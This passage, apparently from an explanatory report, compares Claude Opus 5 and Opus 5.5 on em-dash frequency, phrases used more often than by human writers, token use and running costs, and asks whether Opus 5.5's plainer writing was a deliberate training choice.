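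The same study found that Opus 5 used 2.92 em-dashes per 1,000 words, while Opus 5.5 used 0.015, far fewer than the human writers. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, guesses that developers test for well-known signs of AI writing and try to remove them. If so, the em-dash is a poor target for helping readers, because replacing it with a comma doesn't change the vocabulary, the metaphors or the order of the explanation. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did.

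Opus 5.5 writes plainer sentences without using more tokens overall. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says the model tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens than Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it costs 40% less to run. Clark and colleagues' five coding sessions cost $53.53 with Opus 5 and $12.35 with Opus 5.5. The newer model's price per token is only 20% lower, which alone would have reduced the cost of the Opus 5 sessions to about $43.

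Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, takes the improvement in Opus 5.5 as a sign that readability is a training choice. That may be right, but the improvement could also be a side effect of another change Anthropic made, and neither Clark and colleagues nor Graphite can tell which explanation is correct. The bills show that a model doesn't have to write dense sentences to save tokens.
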